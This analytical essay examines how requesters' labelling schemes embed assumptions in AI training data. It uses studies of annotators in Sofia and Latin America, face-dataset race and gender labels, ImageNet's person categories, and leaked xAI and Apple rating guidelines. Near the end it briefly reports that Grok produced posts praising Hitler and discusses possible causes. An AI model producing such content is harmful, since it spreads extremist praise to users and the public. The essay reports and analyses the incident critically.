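# Whose Categories? Requesters' Labelling Schemes and Annotators' Worldviews in AI Training Data

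## How labelled datasets are made and who decides the categories

Data annotation, or labelling, means attaching descriptions to images, texts and other material so that a machine learning model can learn from them. A label may be the word "dog" beside a photograph, an outline around a car, or the verdict "hateful" on a social media post. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to machine learning datasets, describes training as adjusting a model's variables until its output matches what its makers want. When a model learns from labels, the labels are the output its makers want, so this training teaches it only the distinctions the labels make.

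The annotators who assign the labels seldom choose the categories. These usually come from the requester, the company or research group that orders the data. Its category scheme sets out the permitted labels, with definitions, examples and rules for doubtful cases. Requesters often reach annotators through an intermediary, either an outsourcing firm with its own managers or an online platform that passes tasks to individuals. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, for example, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied a labelling firm in Sofia whose annotators were refugees and migrants from the Middle East and whose clients were mostly in Europe and North America. Critics of such arrangements argue that requesters impose their worldview on annotators and, through them, on AI systems.

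### An image and a post

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAM 3* how they built the training data for Meta's model of the same name, which finds and outlines every object matching a short phrase. They drew images from a large pool with the help of an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts. The ontology is based on Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, and has 22.4 million entries under 17 top-level categories.

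One AI model proposes phrases for the photograph, such as "mirror". Another model outlines the pixels it classifies as the mirror. An annotator accepts or rejects that outline, and a further check determines whether every mirror in the picture has one. If the picture fails, a person adds, removes or redraws outlines by hand. Annotators may also reject a phrase as too ambiguous or impossible to locate, but a machine generates the phrases using the requester's catalogue.

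One example of ambiguity that Carion and colleagues give for their task is whether a mirror includes its frame. They designed their guidelines to minimise such doubts. For the test data, they also collected answers from three experts and accepted more than one reading when scoring.

Early in the project, annotators did all the checking, and the researchers collected 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The researchers then trained a language model on the annotators' verdicts and used it for much of the checking, which roughly doubled the output and let people concentrate on the hard cases. The next phase added 122 million pairs. The early annotators' verdicts therefore shaped labels on pictures that no annotator had looked at.

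For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers independently labelled each tweet, marking whether it was hateful, whether the hate was violent and which group it targeted. The definition of hate came from Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, so the company under audit set the central category, rather than the researchers or annotators. The researchers used this definition because they wanted to know whether Twitter enforced its own rule, which labels based on annotators' personal ideas of hate would not have shown. Even with training and a common definition, annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful.

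When several annotators label the same item, their labels usually have to be combined into one before a model can learn from them, a step known as aggregation. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label tweets in African languages as "hate", "abusive/offensive" or "neutral", with another native speaker overseeing quality in each language. They kept the majority label, which needed two votes out of three or three out of four. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) records that "hate" took priority when four votes split evenly, so a tweet that two annotators called hateful and two called neutral entered the dataset as hate. This rule reflects the requester's preference, presumably for labelling too much as hate over missing some. Tweets in the wrong language received the label "indeterminate", a residual category for whatever the scheme does not name, and the team later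 dropped them.

Commercial labelling usually involves more people. At the firms Miceli and colleagues visited, managers briefed the annotators, reviewers corrected the labels, quality analysts checked the results, and doubts that nobody could settle went to the client. Some requesters involve annotators in defining the categories. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) describes a project on how online texts advocate for, oppose, help or harm people. The researchers hired four annotators through a staffing agency for eight weeks and refined the definitions with them in group discussions.

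### Rating a chatbot's answers

In much annotation for chatbots, the annotator instead reads a model's answers and picks the better one or scores each of them. Developers then train the model towards the answers that people preferred. The category scheme here is a rating guide, or rubric. It defines what a good answer is, so the value judgement is much more obvious than in a scheme for raw data, which defines what an item is.

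*InterMT* (2025) presents a dataset of conversations that mix text and images. The researchers set the dimensions for rating, including awareness of context, helpfulness and completeness, and consistency between image and text. They wrote guidelines to standardise the criteria and gave them to an outside annotation firm, which chose the annotators and ran the whole process. The researchers never dealt with the annotators directly, so an annotator with a different idea of helpfulness would have had to raise it with the firm.

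Developers only sometimes disclose who their raters are. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, reports that the annotators for Anthropic's 2022 work all lived in the United States. About 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic recruited them through Mechanical Turk and Upwork and did not filter them by how far they agreed. For its later Claude 3 model, the company said instead that several "data work platforms" engage and manage the workers, who choose preferred answers, score outputs against a range of criteria and probe the model for safety problems.

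### Worldview, ideology and classification

"Worldview" here means a set of assumptions about what kinds of things exist and which differences between them matter. People can hold such assumptions all their lives without stating them. "Ideology" is a narrower term for a position on how society ought to be ordered, which people can declare, defend and oppose. Category schemes can fall anywhere between the two.

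The mirror frame is a harmless case, but a list that a client emailed to the firm in Sofia is less so. The client, a local computer vision company, asked annotators to mark each face in a set of photographs as male or female, to call anyone over 65 "old", and to choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The company may have had no political purpose, but its list mixes nationalities with broad racial groups and has no category for Arab people, though the annotators themselves came from the Middle East.

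Conventions of this kind are hard to notice for people who share them. *Datasets Have Worldviews*, an explainer from PAIR, Google's research group on people and AI, warns that a dataset that feels neutral may just reflect a worldview the reader is used to.

The best examples of the far end of the range come from *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), which supplied much of the critique's vocabulary. Under apartheid, the South African state sorted its people into four racial groups to segregate them. More than 100,000 people appealed against their classification, and most lost. Medical categories can also contain moral judgements without being part of a political programme. Bowker and Star report that by 1930 the international rules on causes of death treated an adult's starvation as misfortune and a child's as homicide.

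Bowker and Star define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work. An ideal system would follow consistent principles, put each thing in exactly one box and have a box for everything. They found no working system that met these conditions and doubt that any could. Their main case is the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to count illness and death. Some cultures accept spirit possession as a cause of death, but the Western-oriented death certificate does not, so such a death can be recorded as a "non-existent disease". The statistics are then complete but omit the cause as the dead person's community understood it. A labelling scheme that requires one label for every item can likewise produce a complete dataset that omits how some people understand the items.

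Bowker and Star write that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They call this inescapable and not inherently bad, but also an ethical choice and therefore dangerous. They also show how unwieldy a scheme can become without simplification. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and full instructions would have filled 61 volumes of a thousand pages each. Critics of data labelling sometimes stop after finding that a scheme favours some viewpoint, which proves little if every scheme does. They still have to show which viewpoint it is, what the alternatives were, and who loses by the choice.

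Categories also become harder to question with use, which Bowker and Star call naturalisation. As people settle into a group that uses a category, they forget that somebody made it and that it could have been different. Their example is the light switch, which nobody in an industrial country finds strange. Similarly, a new annotator might ask why old age begins at 65, but after labelling several thousand faces may no longer think to ask.

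### Symbolic power

Naturalisation explains how a category comes to feel obvious, but not why one party's categories prevail over another's. To explain that, the critics turn to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In his 1987 lecture *What Makes a Social Class?*, Bourdieu describes symbolic power as the power to impose "the legitimate vision of the social world and of its divisions". He borrows an image from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which the stars are already there but a constellation begins to exist only when someone selects and names it.

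Naming works this way only under certain conditions. In *Identity and Representation*, Bourdieu gives the example of Occitan, a single name for many dialects of southern France. Activists who speak of one language and one region may help to create that region, provided that people recognise their authority and the inhabitants have enough in common for the name to fit. Once a division is recognised, it looks natural, and people stop seeing it as the outcome of a struggle. Bourdieu calls such divisions arbitrary, meaning that others were possible and that the interests of those in power helped to decide between them.

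Miceli and colleagues applied Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power to labelling. The annotators they met mostly found the labels self-evident and assumed that the client knew best. The comparison is illuminating but has two weaknesses. First, Bourdieu's chief holder of symbolic power in modern societies is the state, which can give its categories the force of law. A requester has only a contract and a budget, and can decide what goes into a dataset without changing what any annotator believes. Second, annotators who call a category obvious may have come to see an imposed category as natural, as Bourdieu's followers would argue, or they may have agreed with it all along. Interviews with people already on the job cannot show which explanation is right. It would help to have annotators sort the same items in their own terms before they saw the scheme.

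### Two claims under one slogan

"A dataset is a worldview", wrote Hannah Davis, who works with machine learning, in a passage quoted in FlowingData's *dataset as worldview* (2020). Davis says a dataset contains the worldviews of both the labellers and the taxonomies the organisers created. Other critics agree about the taxonomies but argue that labellers' views fail to reach the data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) leans this way. It criticises requesters for treating annotators as interchangeable, arguing that an annotator's social position is "a primary variable in data quality", and warns that standard categories flatten lived experience.

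The slogan combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the requester's categories reflect a particular worldview, and the second is that the annotators' own understanding of the items is missing from the labels.

Suppose a post mocks the way people from one region speak. A requester defines hate as an attack on certain protected groups, and regional origin is not on the list. All four annotators already think about hate in the same way, so they label the post "offensive", as they would have done without instructions. The scheme contains a definite view of who deserves protection, but the labels still reflect what the annotators thought. Now suppose the requester drops the definition and asks the annotators to judge for themselves whether the post is insulting. Three say no. The fourth, who grew up in the region, says yes, but the final label follows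 the majority and is "not insulting". The requester has imposed almost no view of what an insult is, yet the dataset omits the judgement of the one annotator who knew the insult from experience.

The face-labelling job in Sofia resembles the case with the protected groups. The client's list clearly reflected assumptions about sex, age and ethnicity, but the annotators found the work easy, and the colleague who managed the project could not remember anyone asking him a question about it. Miceli and colleagues report that across the projects they observed, the clients' labels mostly matched what the annotators saw for themselves. This is good evidence for the claim about the scheme but rather weak evidence for the claim about the annotators, since nobody had asked them how they would have sorted the faces without the list.

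## How a list of categories carries assumptions

Annotators do not always find a requester's categories as obvious as the annotators in Sofia did. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) studied annotators in Latin America, beginning with the instructions that requesters send them. Miceli and Posada gathered 210 instruction documents from three online platforms operating in Venezuela and from Alamo, an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires. Between 2019 and 2021 they also held 55 interviews, mostly with annotators, but also with managers and with staff at companies that order labels. They watched annotators at work in Buenos Aires and did some of the platforms' tasks themselves.

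Miceli and Posada use the term "dispositif", which the French philosopher Michel Foucault applied to a network of texts, practices and objects that makes one way of seeing things seem inevitable. They first coded the documents for recurring features, such as types of task, definitions, examples and warnings. They then read selected passages closely for what the requester explained and what it took for granted, and compared the results with the interviews. This method is good at finding assumptions but not at measuring how common they are. Miceli and Posada do not say how many of the 210 documents contain each kind of assumption. They also recruited the platform annotators through online worker groups and personal contacts, which may have favoured people with something to say about the job.

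### Names, boundaries and examples

A requester first decides what to have labelled. One social media company asked annotators whether posts were "building awareness", which it defined as giving information about a brand, product or other object. A post recommending a restaurant for its karaoke counted, but one that only mentioned eating there did not. Miceli and Posada point out that personal and political content did not count either. A post about a strike might build awareness in the ordinary sense, but the company wanted something closer to advertising. An annotator could apply this definition without believing it, but the labels could mislead anyone who later used them without the definition and took them as a record of which posts inform the public.

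Other assumptions come from a category's name. In one scheme, "foreign language" meant any language except English, so Spanish, the annotators' own language, counted as foreign. The name assumes an English speaker's point of view. The boundary may be sensible for an English-language product, but if the requester had called the category "not English", annotators would have put the same items in it and a model would have learned the same distinction.

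Examples can narrow a category that has a general name. The only examples of "mail truck" in the instructions were US Postal Service vehicles, so an annotator who sees another country's post van has to guess whether it belongs. If annotators exclude such vans, the category becomes "US mail truck" without anyone having decided that it should.

Yolima, who labelled images for the platform Tasksource, told Miceli and Posada that she made most of her mistakes on the parts of a bathroom, because what she considered a shower was something else to the platform. Although nobody would call a list of bathroom fittings ideological, this is one of the clearest cases in the study of an annotator's own understanding disappearing from the data, because the platform treated it as error.

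At Alamo, one requester let annotators invent the categories. They had to sort the vehicles in road footage into classes that did not overlap and name the classes in Spanish. But the requester wanted "neutral Spanish", probably with a larger market in mind, which ruled out Argentine idioms the annotators would normally have used. Annotators and managers then argued over which words the requester would consider neutral. Miceli and Posada observed many projects at the firm, and this was the only one in which annotators helped to create the categories.

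Requesters on the platform Workerhub defined hate speech as hostility towards people because of a "protected attribute". Miceli and Posada trace these attributes to US law and object that the definition neglects caste and economic class. Under such a definition, a post calling for violence against the people of a slum would count as hate speech only if the annotator could connect it with race, religion or another protected attribute.

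Gonzalo, an annotator on the same platform, complained instead that the examples in the instructions were too simple to settle real cases. He said a sentence like "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful. If he was right, the list of attributes cannot be the reason, because US law does protect people from discrimination based on national origin. The requester would have had to make a further distinction, perhaps between attacking a group and making a demand about immigration, and annotators could learn it only by having their answers marked wrong. Miceli and Posada present his case as a clash of worldviews, which it may be, but the definition was also vague.

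### One answer for every item

Requesters often insist on exactly one answer. In a facial recognition task, annotators had to assign each face to one of six groups: "White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, Ambiguous". Many of the annotators Miceli and Posada interviewed could make no sense of this kind of list. In Venezuela, "Latinx or Hispanic" would cover nearly everybody, including people an annotator might otherwise call white or Black, and a Black Venezuelan is not African American. The list also matches official American practice poorly. The 1990 US census, for example, asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, so a person could be both Hispanic and white.

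The residual category, "Ambiguous", did not solve the problem. Annotators could choose it only if they could not identify the person's race. This rule assumes that everyone has a single race and that any ambiguity comes from the annotator's lack of information. It leaves annotators without a suitable label for a person of mixed descent, even when the photograph is clear.

In another task, the options for a face were "male", "female" and "other". The requester reserved "other" for boxes that contained no face, although it looks like a third gender. A researcher who later used the "other" labels to count people outside the two genders would instead get the number of boxes without a face.

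Rules for doubtful cases can contain assumptions too. Annotators who rated results for a search engine learned that "apple" might mean the computer brand, the fruit or the music company, and that they should normally consider only the "dominant or common" meaning. Which meaning is dominant depends on the group of people, and the requester's example was explicitly about the United States. That is reasonable if Americans typed the queries, but an annotator in Caracas then has to guess the habits of people in another country.

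Miceli and Posada found that most classification tasks on the platforms offered only two labels. One task asked annotators to mark images as racist or not racist. One image showed cartoon figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven, and the requester told annotators not to count this type of content as racist. Miceli and Posada considered it plainly antisemitic. The requester may have classed antisemitism as religious hatred and dealt with it elsewhere, but with only two labels, annotators who followed the instruction had to mark the image as not racist. A model trained on those labels would learn it as an example of non-racist content.

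Requesters sometimes leave out a category because they didn't think of it. A document for labelling road scenes told annotators to use the label "pedestrian" for people sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge. A later update added the label "pedestrian lying down" for people lying on benches or on the ground. Miceli and Posada conclude that the requester had overlooked people who lie or sleep in the street. Nothing suggests the omission was deliberate, and the requester corrected it, but it was serious because labels of this kind help to train self-driving cars. Until the update, annotators could not record that a person was lying down, because on all three platforms they could neither change the labels on the screen nor suggest new ones.

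### Race and gender labels on faces

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, looked for the reasoning behind the categories in face datasets. They read the documentation for 92 image databases used in face analysis, which they had identified from 277 research papers published between 2014 and 2019. Thirty-three had a gender label on every image, and 15 of these also had race labels. Only six of the 15 came with a description of how the race labels were assigned, and only three of those six cited a source for the categories. Explanations were rarer for gender, with four descriptions and two sources among the 33 databases. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, confirms that makers of face datasets hardly ever explain these choices, and warns that this gives "a false impression of objectivity".

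Almost all the databases had the same two genders, but the race categories varied widely. The Radboud Faces Database, from a Dutch university, has two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", which are as specific to the Netherlands as "African American" is to the United States. PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, has the labels "male" and "attractive woman", but no "female" or "attractive man". The MORPH team, which took its photographs from public records, found 33 people whose recorded race was inconsistent. The team settled some cases by majority and others by looking at the pictures until everyone agreed. It labelled people who were still hard to place, such as those of mixed race, "Other". The inconsistent records were evidence that the categories did not fit everyone, and the cleaning removed most of that evidence.

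Some makers give reasons for their categories. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of members of parliament for testing face analysis systems, labels people by skin type instead of race because its makers considered racial labels unstable. They kept "male" and "female" because the systems they wanted to test used those two labels. Other researchers may disagree with either decision, but they can see the reasons for it.

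One set of race labels shows how much a scheme can change with its purpose. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) reports that the makers of the FairFace dataset started from the race categories commonly accepted in the United States. They dropped two for lack of images and divided "Asian" into Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, leaving seven categories. Maluleke and colleagues wanted to study race in the output of image generators, and found the seven too ambiguous to judge by eye. They reduced them to Black, white, and "Non-Black or Non-white", and added "Cannot Determine" for doubtful faces. The third category groups Koreans, Mexicans and Iranians together only because the scheme counts them as neither Black nor white. This may be adequate for studying how often a generator produces Black and white faces, but it would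 be useless for studying how the same generator treats Koreans.

The same label can also mean different things in different datasets. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared four face datasets, including BFW and FairFace, that all sort people into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a separate classifier, a program that predicts labels, on each dataset, expecting it to learn whatever rules the annotators had followed. Each classifier did better on new faces from its own dataset than on the other three on average. The classifier trained on BFW, for example, matched 90% of the labels in BFW but only 64% of those in FairFace.

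To test whether this only reflected different kinds of faces in the datasets, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. With one exception, classifiers from the same dataset agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode conflicting rules about race. But the differences in agreement were fairly small, so the choice of photographs may still explain part of the disagreement.

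They then collected between 27 and 49 photographs from each of eight ethnic groups, two groups per racial category, and measured how far the four classifiers agreed on them. On the scale they used, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
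| East and South East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

In every region the classifiers agreed much more about one group than about the other. Khan and Fu argue that the datasets contain stereotypes, so that a Korean face fits "Asian" and a Filipino face often does not. "Black" was the most consistent of the four categories across the datasets, at 0.78 compared with 0.615 for "White", and they similarly suspect that this is because the datasets include only a narrow range of Black faces. The pattern is strong, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the samples are small and one team chose the photographs.

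This matters because developers use these datasets to check whether a system works equally well for everyone. A system could score well on "Asian" but badly on Filipinos, and the test would not reveal it. The study also complicates the charge that requesters impose their categories, because four teams with nearly the same list produced four different versions of race. A list alone therefore does not determine the labels. The choice of photographs and the labellers also influenced the results, but classifiers trained on the finished data cannot show how much each contributed.

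### The people in ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures that did much to start the current era of AI. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton began WordNet in 1985. In 2009 the ImageNet team started searching the web for pictures of WordNet's nouns. More than 50,000 annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then checked over 160 million candidate images. An annotator saw one concept with its definition and clicked on every picture that contained it. The full dataset grew to 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 were categories of people.

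*Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay that Crawford and Paglen wrote to accompany two art exhibitions, described some of these categories. ImageNet's labels for people included "losers", "debtors" and "kleptomaniacs", as well as many racist and misogynistic slurs. A child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser". "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" were separate categories, which assumes that a photograph can show a person's academic rank.

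Crawford and Paglen look for politics at three levels of a dataset: the hierarchy of categories, the individual category, and the label on each picture. In ImageNet's hierarchy, the only sexes under "natural object" were the male and the female body. Including a category such as "debtor" assumes that debtors have something visible in common. Labelling someone's picture "debtor" asserts that the person is a debtor. Crawford and Paglen conclude that training data cannot have a "neutral" vantage point, even if offensive terms are deleted.

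Their essay also discusses JAFFE, a small set of photographs in which ten Japanese women pose facial expressions, and accuses its makers of assuming a fixed relationship between a person's expression and her true emotional state. Michael Lyons, one of those makers, rejects this account. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, found serious flaws in the essay's critique of training sets and called its stance on consent self-contradictory, because the exhibitions showed people's faces without asking them. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, disputed each of the essay's claims about JAFFE. His objections are a reason not to rely on the essay for JAFFE, but they matter less for ImageNet, because the team that maintains that dataset reached conclusions similar to the essay's about many of the same categories.

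That team had started its own review in 2018 and published a first account within days of the essay. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) asked twelve graduate students to flag any of the 2,832 categories of people that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or that might offend when applied to a stranger, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". The students flagged 1,593 categories, which contained 600,040 images. Annotators on Mechanical Turk then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the other 1,239 called up a mental picture. Only 158 categories, with 133,697 images, scored 4 or more. These included "skier" and "trumpeter" but not "vegetarian" or "epidemiologist". By the maintainers' own tests, about 94% of the categories of people were unsuitable for training image recognition.

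The maintainers also explain how a harmless word can produce a stereotype. People from the Bahamas do not look different from everybody else, but search engines returned the most distinctive pictures for "Bahamian", which showed people in traditional costume. Yang and colleagues report that annotators agreed only on the most distinctive pictures. ImageNet accepted a picture only when enough annotators agreed on it, so the quality check made the stereotype stronger. Because the scheme called for pictures of every noun, this could happen without the requester or the annotators believing that Bahamians normally dress this way.

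The audit also relied on assumptions. The twelve students came from four countries, but all worked in one department at an American university. When people rated mental pictures, their scores depended on which words they knew, so "cotter", an old word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70 and "peasant" 3.36. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, although nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is a daughter. For a further check on the variety of people in the pictures, Yang and colleagues took their list of attributes from US anti-discrimination law, much as the requesters on Workerhub did. They acknowledge several of these limits and warn that a "safe" label is not necessarily one that anybody can or should infer from a picture.

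ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 categories of people from the full dataset. The new version has 158 such categories, which would mean that 2,674 were removed. The announcement does not explain the difference. The 1,000 categories that researchers use most stayed the same, and the only categories of people among them are "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player".

Developers were slow to adopt the removals. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined 65 models trained on versions of ImageNet, all from a large public library of image models. Only one used the revised full dataset, although developers had trained 20 of the 65 since its release. Twenty-four used the 2011 version, which was no longer available from the official website. Luccioni and Crawford also argue that problematic categories and images remain, and that sorting people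 into fixed identities by appearance, which they call "automated essentialism", is wrong in principle.

### When is an assumption objectionable?

Bowker and Star hold that every category favours some viewpoint. If so, critics need a further reason to object to a particular assumption, and one such reason is that it does not fit the place where the system will be used. Miceli and Posada complain that requesters' categories may mean little to the annotators or to the communities that the system affects, but these are separate problems. If a delivery company wants a model for streets in Ohio, US mail trucks are the right examples even if the annotator lives in Caracas and has never seen one, though the annotator may need better instructions. If the company uses the same model in Venezuela, the category is wrong, and it would be just as wrong if Americans had labelled every picture.

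A label can also claim more than anyone could know from the item. WordNet correctly lists "loser" as a word English speakers use, but applying it to a photograph of a child makes a claim about that child for which the photograph offers no evidence. The race labels raise a similar problem, because whether a person is white depends on facts about ancestry and identity that a face does not settle. Annotators can support the narrower claim that annotators in their country would probably call the person white, and a requester could avoid much of the trouble by claiming only that.

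The harm a mistake could do also matters. Whether a mirror includes its frame is an arbitrary decision, but any consistent rule will do because little depends on it. When a scheme concerns people lying in the road, its author has a duty to look for what the list leaves out. Nobody can foresee everything a camera will record, so it would be unfair to blame a requester for every omission, but a requester who could easily have discovered a dangerous gap and did not try, or who learned of it and left it there, can fairly be blamed. By this standard, the requester who added "pedestrian lying down" did the right thing, though late.

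Explaining a category helps users, but it does not excuse a bad one. The makers of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark explained why they used two genders, which lets users judge whether that choice suits their purpose, but the dataset still has no category for anyone else. Most of the makers whom Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed gave no such explanation.

None of this depends on why the requester chose the categories. Miceli and Posada mostly blame commercial and legal motives, and they have some direct evidence for the commercial one. Dean, an engineer at a German computer vision company, told them that his team translates the client's business requirements into labels, and that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines". Most of the annotators they asked at Alamo said that when in doubt they would follow the requester, because it knew what it was building and how it planned to sell it.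 "Building awareness" fits this account well, since a company that wants to find promotional posts has a commercial aim and needs no opinion about how society should be ordered.

The legal motive is plausible but less certain, because Miceli and Posada infer it from the wording of the instructions. A company worried about American lawsuits has good reason to copy the list of groups that American law protects, and may never have thought about caste. But that list came out of long political conflict over who deserves protection, so a labelling scheme that copies it contains a political position, even if nobody at the company argued for it or noticed it. Critics are right to point this out, but they go too far if they conclude that the company set out to spread an ideology.

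A company's reason for leaving out a category affects what would make it change the scheme. A company that left out caste because it saw no legal risk will probably add it when a court or a large market demands it, whereas one that opposes protecting caste groups would resist. Both companies could publish the same list, so the only way to tell them apart may be to see how they respond to objections.

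## Political positions written into labelling instructions

Critics usually have to infer the political content of a labelling scheme from what its author named, defined or left out. In 2025, journalists obtained instructions from two American companies for annotators judging an AI model's answers. Both sets dealt openly with political disputes.

### xAI's instructions to its tutors

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, calls its annotators "AI tutors". In February 2025 Business Insider reported on the documents that new tutors received. According to CBS News, these told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Critics of the left use "woke" for views on race and gender that they consider dogmatic, and "cancel culture" for the shunning of people who express unpopular opinions. Neither term has a settled meaning, and people who hold the views in question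 seldom describe them this way. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers had to challenge the chatbot's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

Two further rules sound more even-handed. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. The second rule works well when the evidence is clear, and many journalists follow something like it when they decline to give a false medical claim equal space. But when the question is whether the state should own the railways, a tutor has to decide whether both sides have merit, and may be influenced by a guess at the company's view after reading its warning about woke ideology.

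If Grok explains the gender pay gap partly by discrimination, a tutor looking for woke ideology has a reason to mark the answer down. If Grok instead dismisses discrimination without considering the evidence, the tutor can still object that the answer is inaccurate, but the reported instructions include no matching warning about right-wing dogma. People tend to find more of the errors they are looking for, so the ratings would probably be harsher on left-leaning answers even if every tutor tried to be fair.

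xAI could reply that Grok's errors really did lean left and that the instructions corrected them. Musk has repeatedly accused other AI companies of letting "woke" political correctness corrupt their models, and a model trained on the same sort of internet text might well share their leanings. This is a reasonable defence if xAI had measured which way Grok's answers leaned and by how much. Without a measurement, tutors could not know when they had corrected enough.

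Musk's opinions had long been public, but the leaked documents are evidence that the company had turned them into a task for annotators.

### Apple's guidelines at TransPerfect

In September 2025 POLITICO reported on guidelines that Apple's annotators used at TransPerfect, an intermediary. It compared a 2024 version with one from March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. MobileSyrup (2025), 9to5Mac, AppleInsider and the news aggregator Particle News each summarised part of POLITICO's findings. "DEI" in the table stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, the usual name for programmes that aim to increase the representation of disadvantaged groups.

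| Subject | 2024 guidelines | March 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | Harmful; marked by "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" | Section removed; discrimination still counts as harmful |
| Systemic racism | Mentioned | Removed |
| DEI | Not on the list of sensitive topics | On the list, and "controversial" |
| Other sensitive topics | LGBTQ+ rights, gun control, disputed territories in general | The same, plus elections, vaccines, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan |
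| "Radical" as a political term | Discriminatory | Inflammatory |
| Trump | Less detail | More detail, but no change in how the model should finally behave |
| Apple | No separate category | New category for prompts about the company, its executives and its reputation |

Apple told POLITICO that its work followed its published principles for responsible AI, and denied any shift in approach. TransPerfect also denied the allegations and said there had been more than 70 routine updates to the guidelines over the past year. That is more than one a week, so it is believable that nobody at TransPerfect regarded the March version as special. But a routine update can still change a political position, so the number of updates is weak evidence about what this one changed. Apple's denial is also compatible with every change in the table, because it concerns the company's approach rather than the wording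 of the guidelines.

AppleInsider defended the changes as routine updates to the guidelines and saw no sign that Apple had gone out of its way to suit Trump. Routine updating explains the longer list of topics quite well, since elections, vaccines and Gaza were all fiercely disputed, and a company that sells phones in both India and Pakistan has good commercial reasons to be careful about Kashmir. It explains the deletions less well, because systemic racism was still a current subject.

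The new category for Apple's reputation drew less attention than the changes concerning Trump, but it is the clearest case of a requester writing its own interest into a labelling scheme. Annotators had to treat a question about an Apple executive as sensitive even if they thought it was ordinary.

### The case for the requester

The 2024 guidelines already contained a political position. They classed intolerance as harmful and defined it partly as reluctance to embrace diversity and equality. That definition could cover someone who opposes both discrimination and diversity programmes. Many people would accept it, but it favours one side of a dispute that divides American voters. Apple's critics can reasonably prefer the old position to the new one, but they cannot accurately say that the change made a neutral document political.

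The new wording is not neutral either. Calling DEI controversial accurately describes public opinion in the United States, but annotators who follow this wording must treat as open a question that the earlier guidelines had partly settled. If Apple had removed both passages and said nothing about DEI, annotators would still have needed some way to judge answers about it.

Suppose an annotator has to choose between two answers on whether universities should consider race in admissions. One answer supports the practice, and the other sets out the arguments without a conclusion. If the requester gives no rule, the annotator may choose according to their own politics, and the ratings will reflect the politics of whoever the intermediary happened to hire. A written rule makes the ratings more consistent, and annotators can apply it without agreeing with it. If outsiders get to see the rule, they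 can also examine it more easily than the unstated preferences of 200 annotators.

This is a good argument for having a rule, but it does not justify every rule. One test is whether a rule's author would accept it with the political sides swapped. Apple's list of sensitive topics mostly passes, because it identifies subjects that need care whichever way an answer leans. xAI's instruction does worse, because a company that told its tutors to look for "reactionary ideology" would draw the same complaint from the right that xAI drew from the left, and the complaint would be fair.

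Requesters can also publish their rules. The public learned of both sets of instructions through the press, so people using the products could not take them into account. Secrecy considerably weakens the requesters' case, because the main advantage of a written rule over an annotator's private opinion is that others can read it and object.

### From the instructions to the model

A leaked instruction is good evidence of what a requester asked annotators to do, but weaker evidence of why. Apple may have deleted "systemic racism" to avoid trouble with the new administration, or an editor may have thought the passage on discrimination already covered it.

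The effect on the model is harder still to establish, because annotators are only one influence on it. CBS News describes several stages at which a developer can influence a chatbot's views. In the first, the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Musk asked users of X, his social network, for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", but it is not known whether xAI trained Grok on the replies. Training on the tutors' ratings comes later, in a stage called fine-tuning. Developers also write a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's question. They can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

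In July 2025 Grok produced posts praising Adolf Hitler. PolitiFact concluded that Grok's training, including how xAI told it to respond, and the material it draws on had likely played a role. That conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't establish how much the tutors contributed. A warning about woke ideology is very different from a request for praise of Hitler, and a change to the system prompt or a batch of extremist posts could have had this effect even if the ratings played no part.

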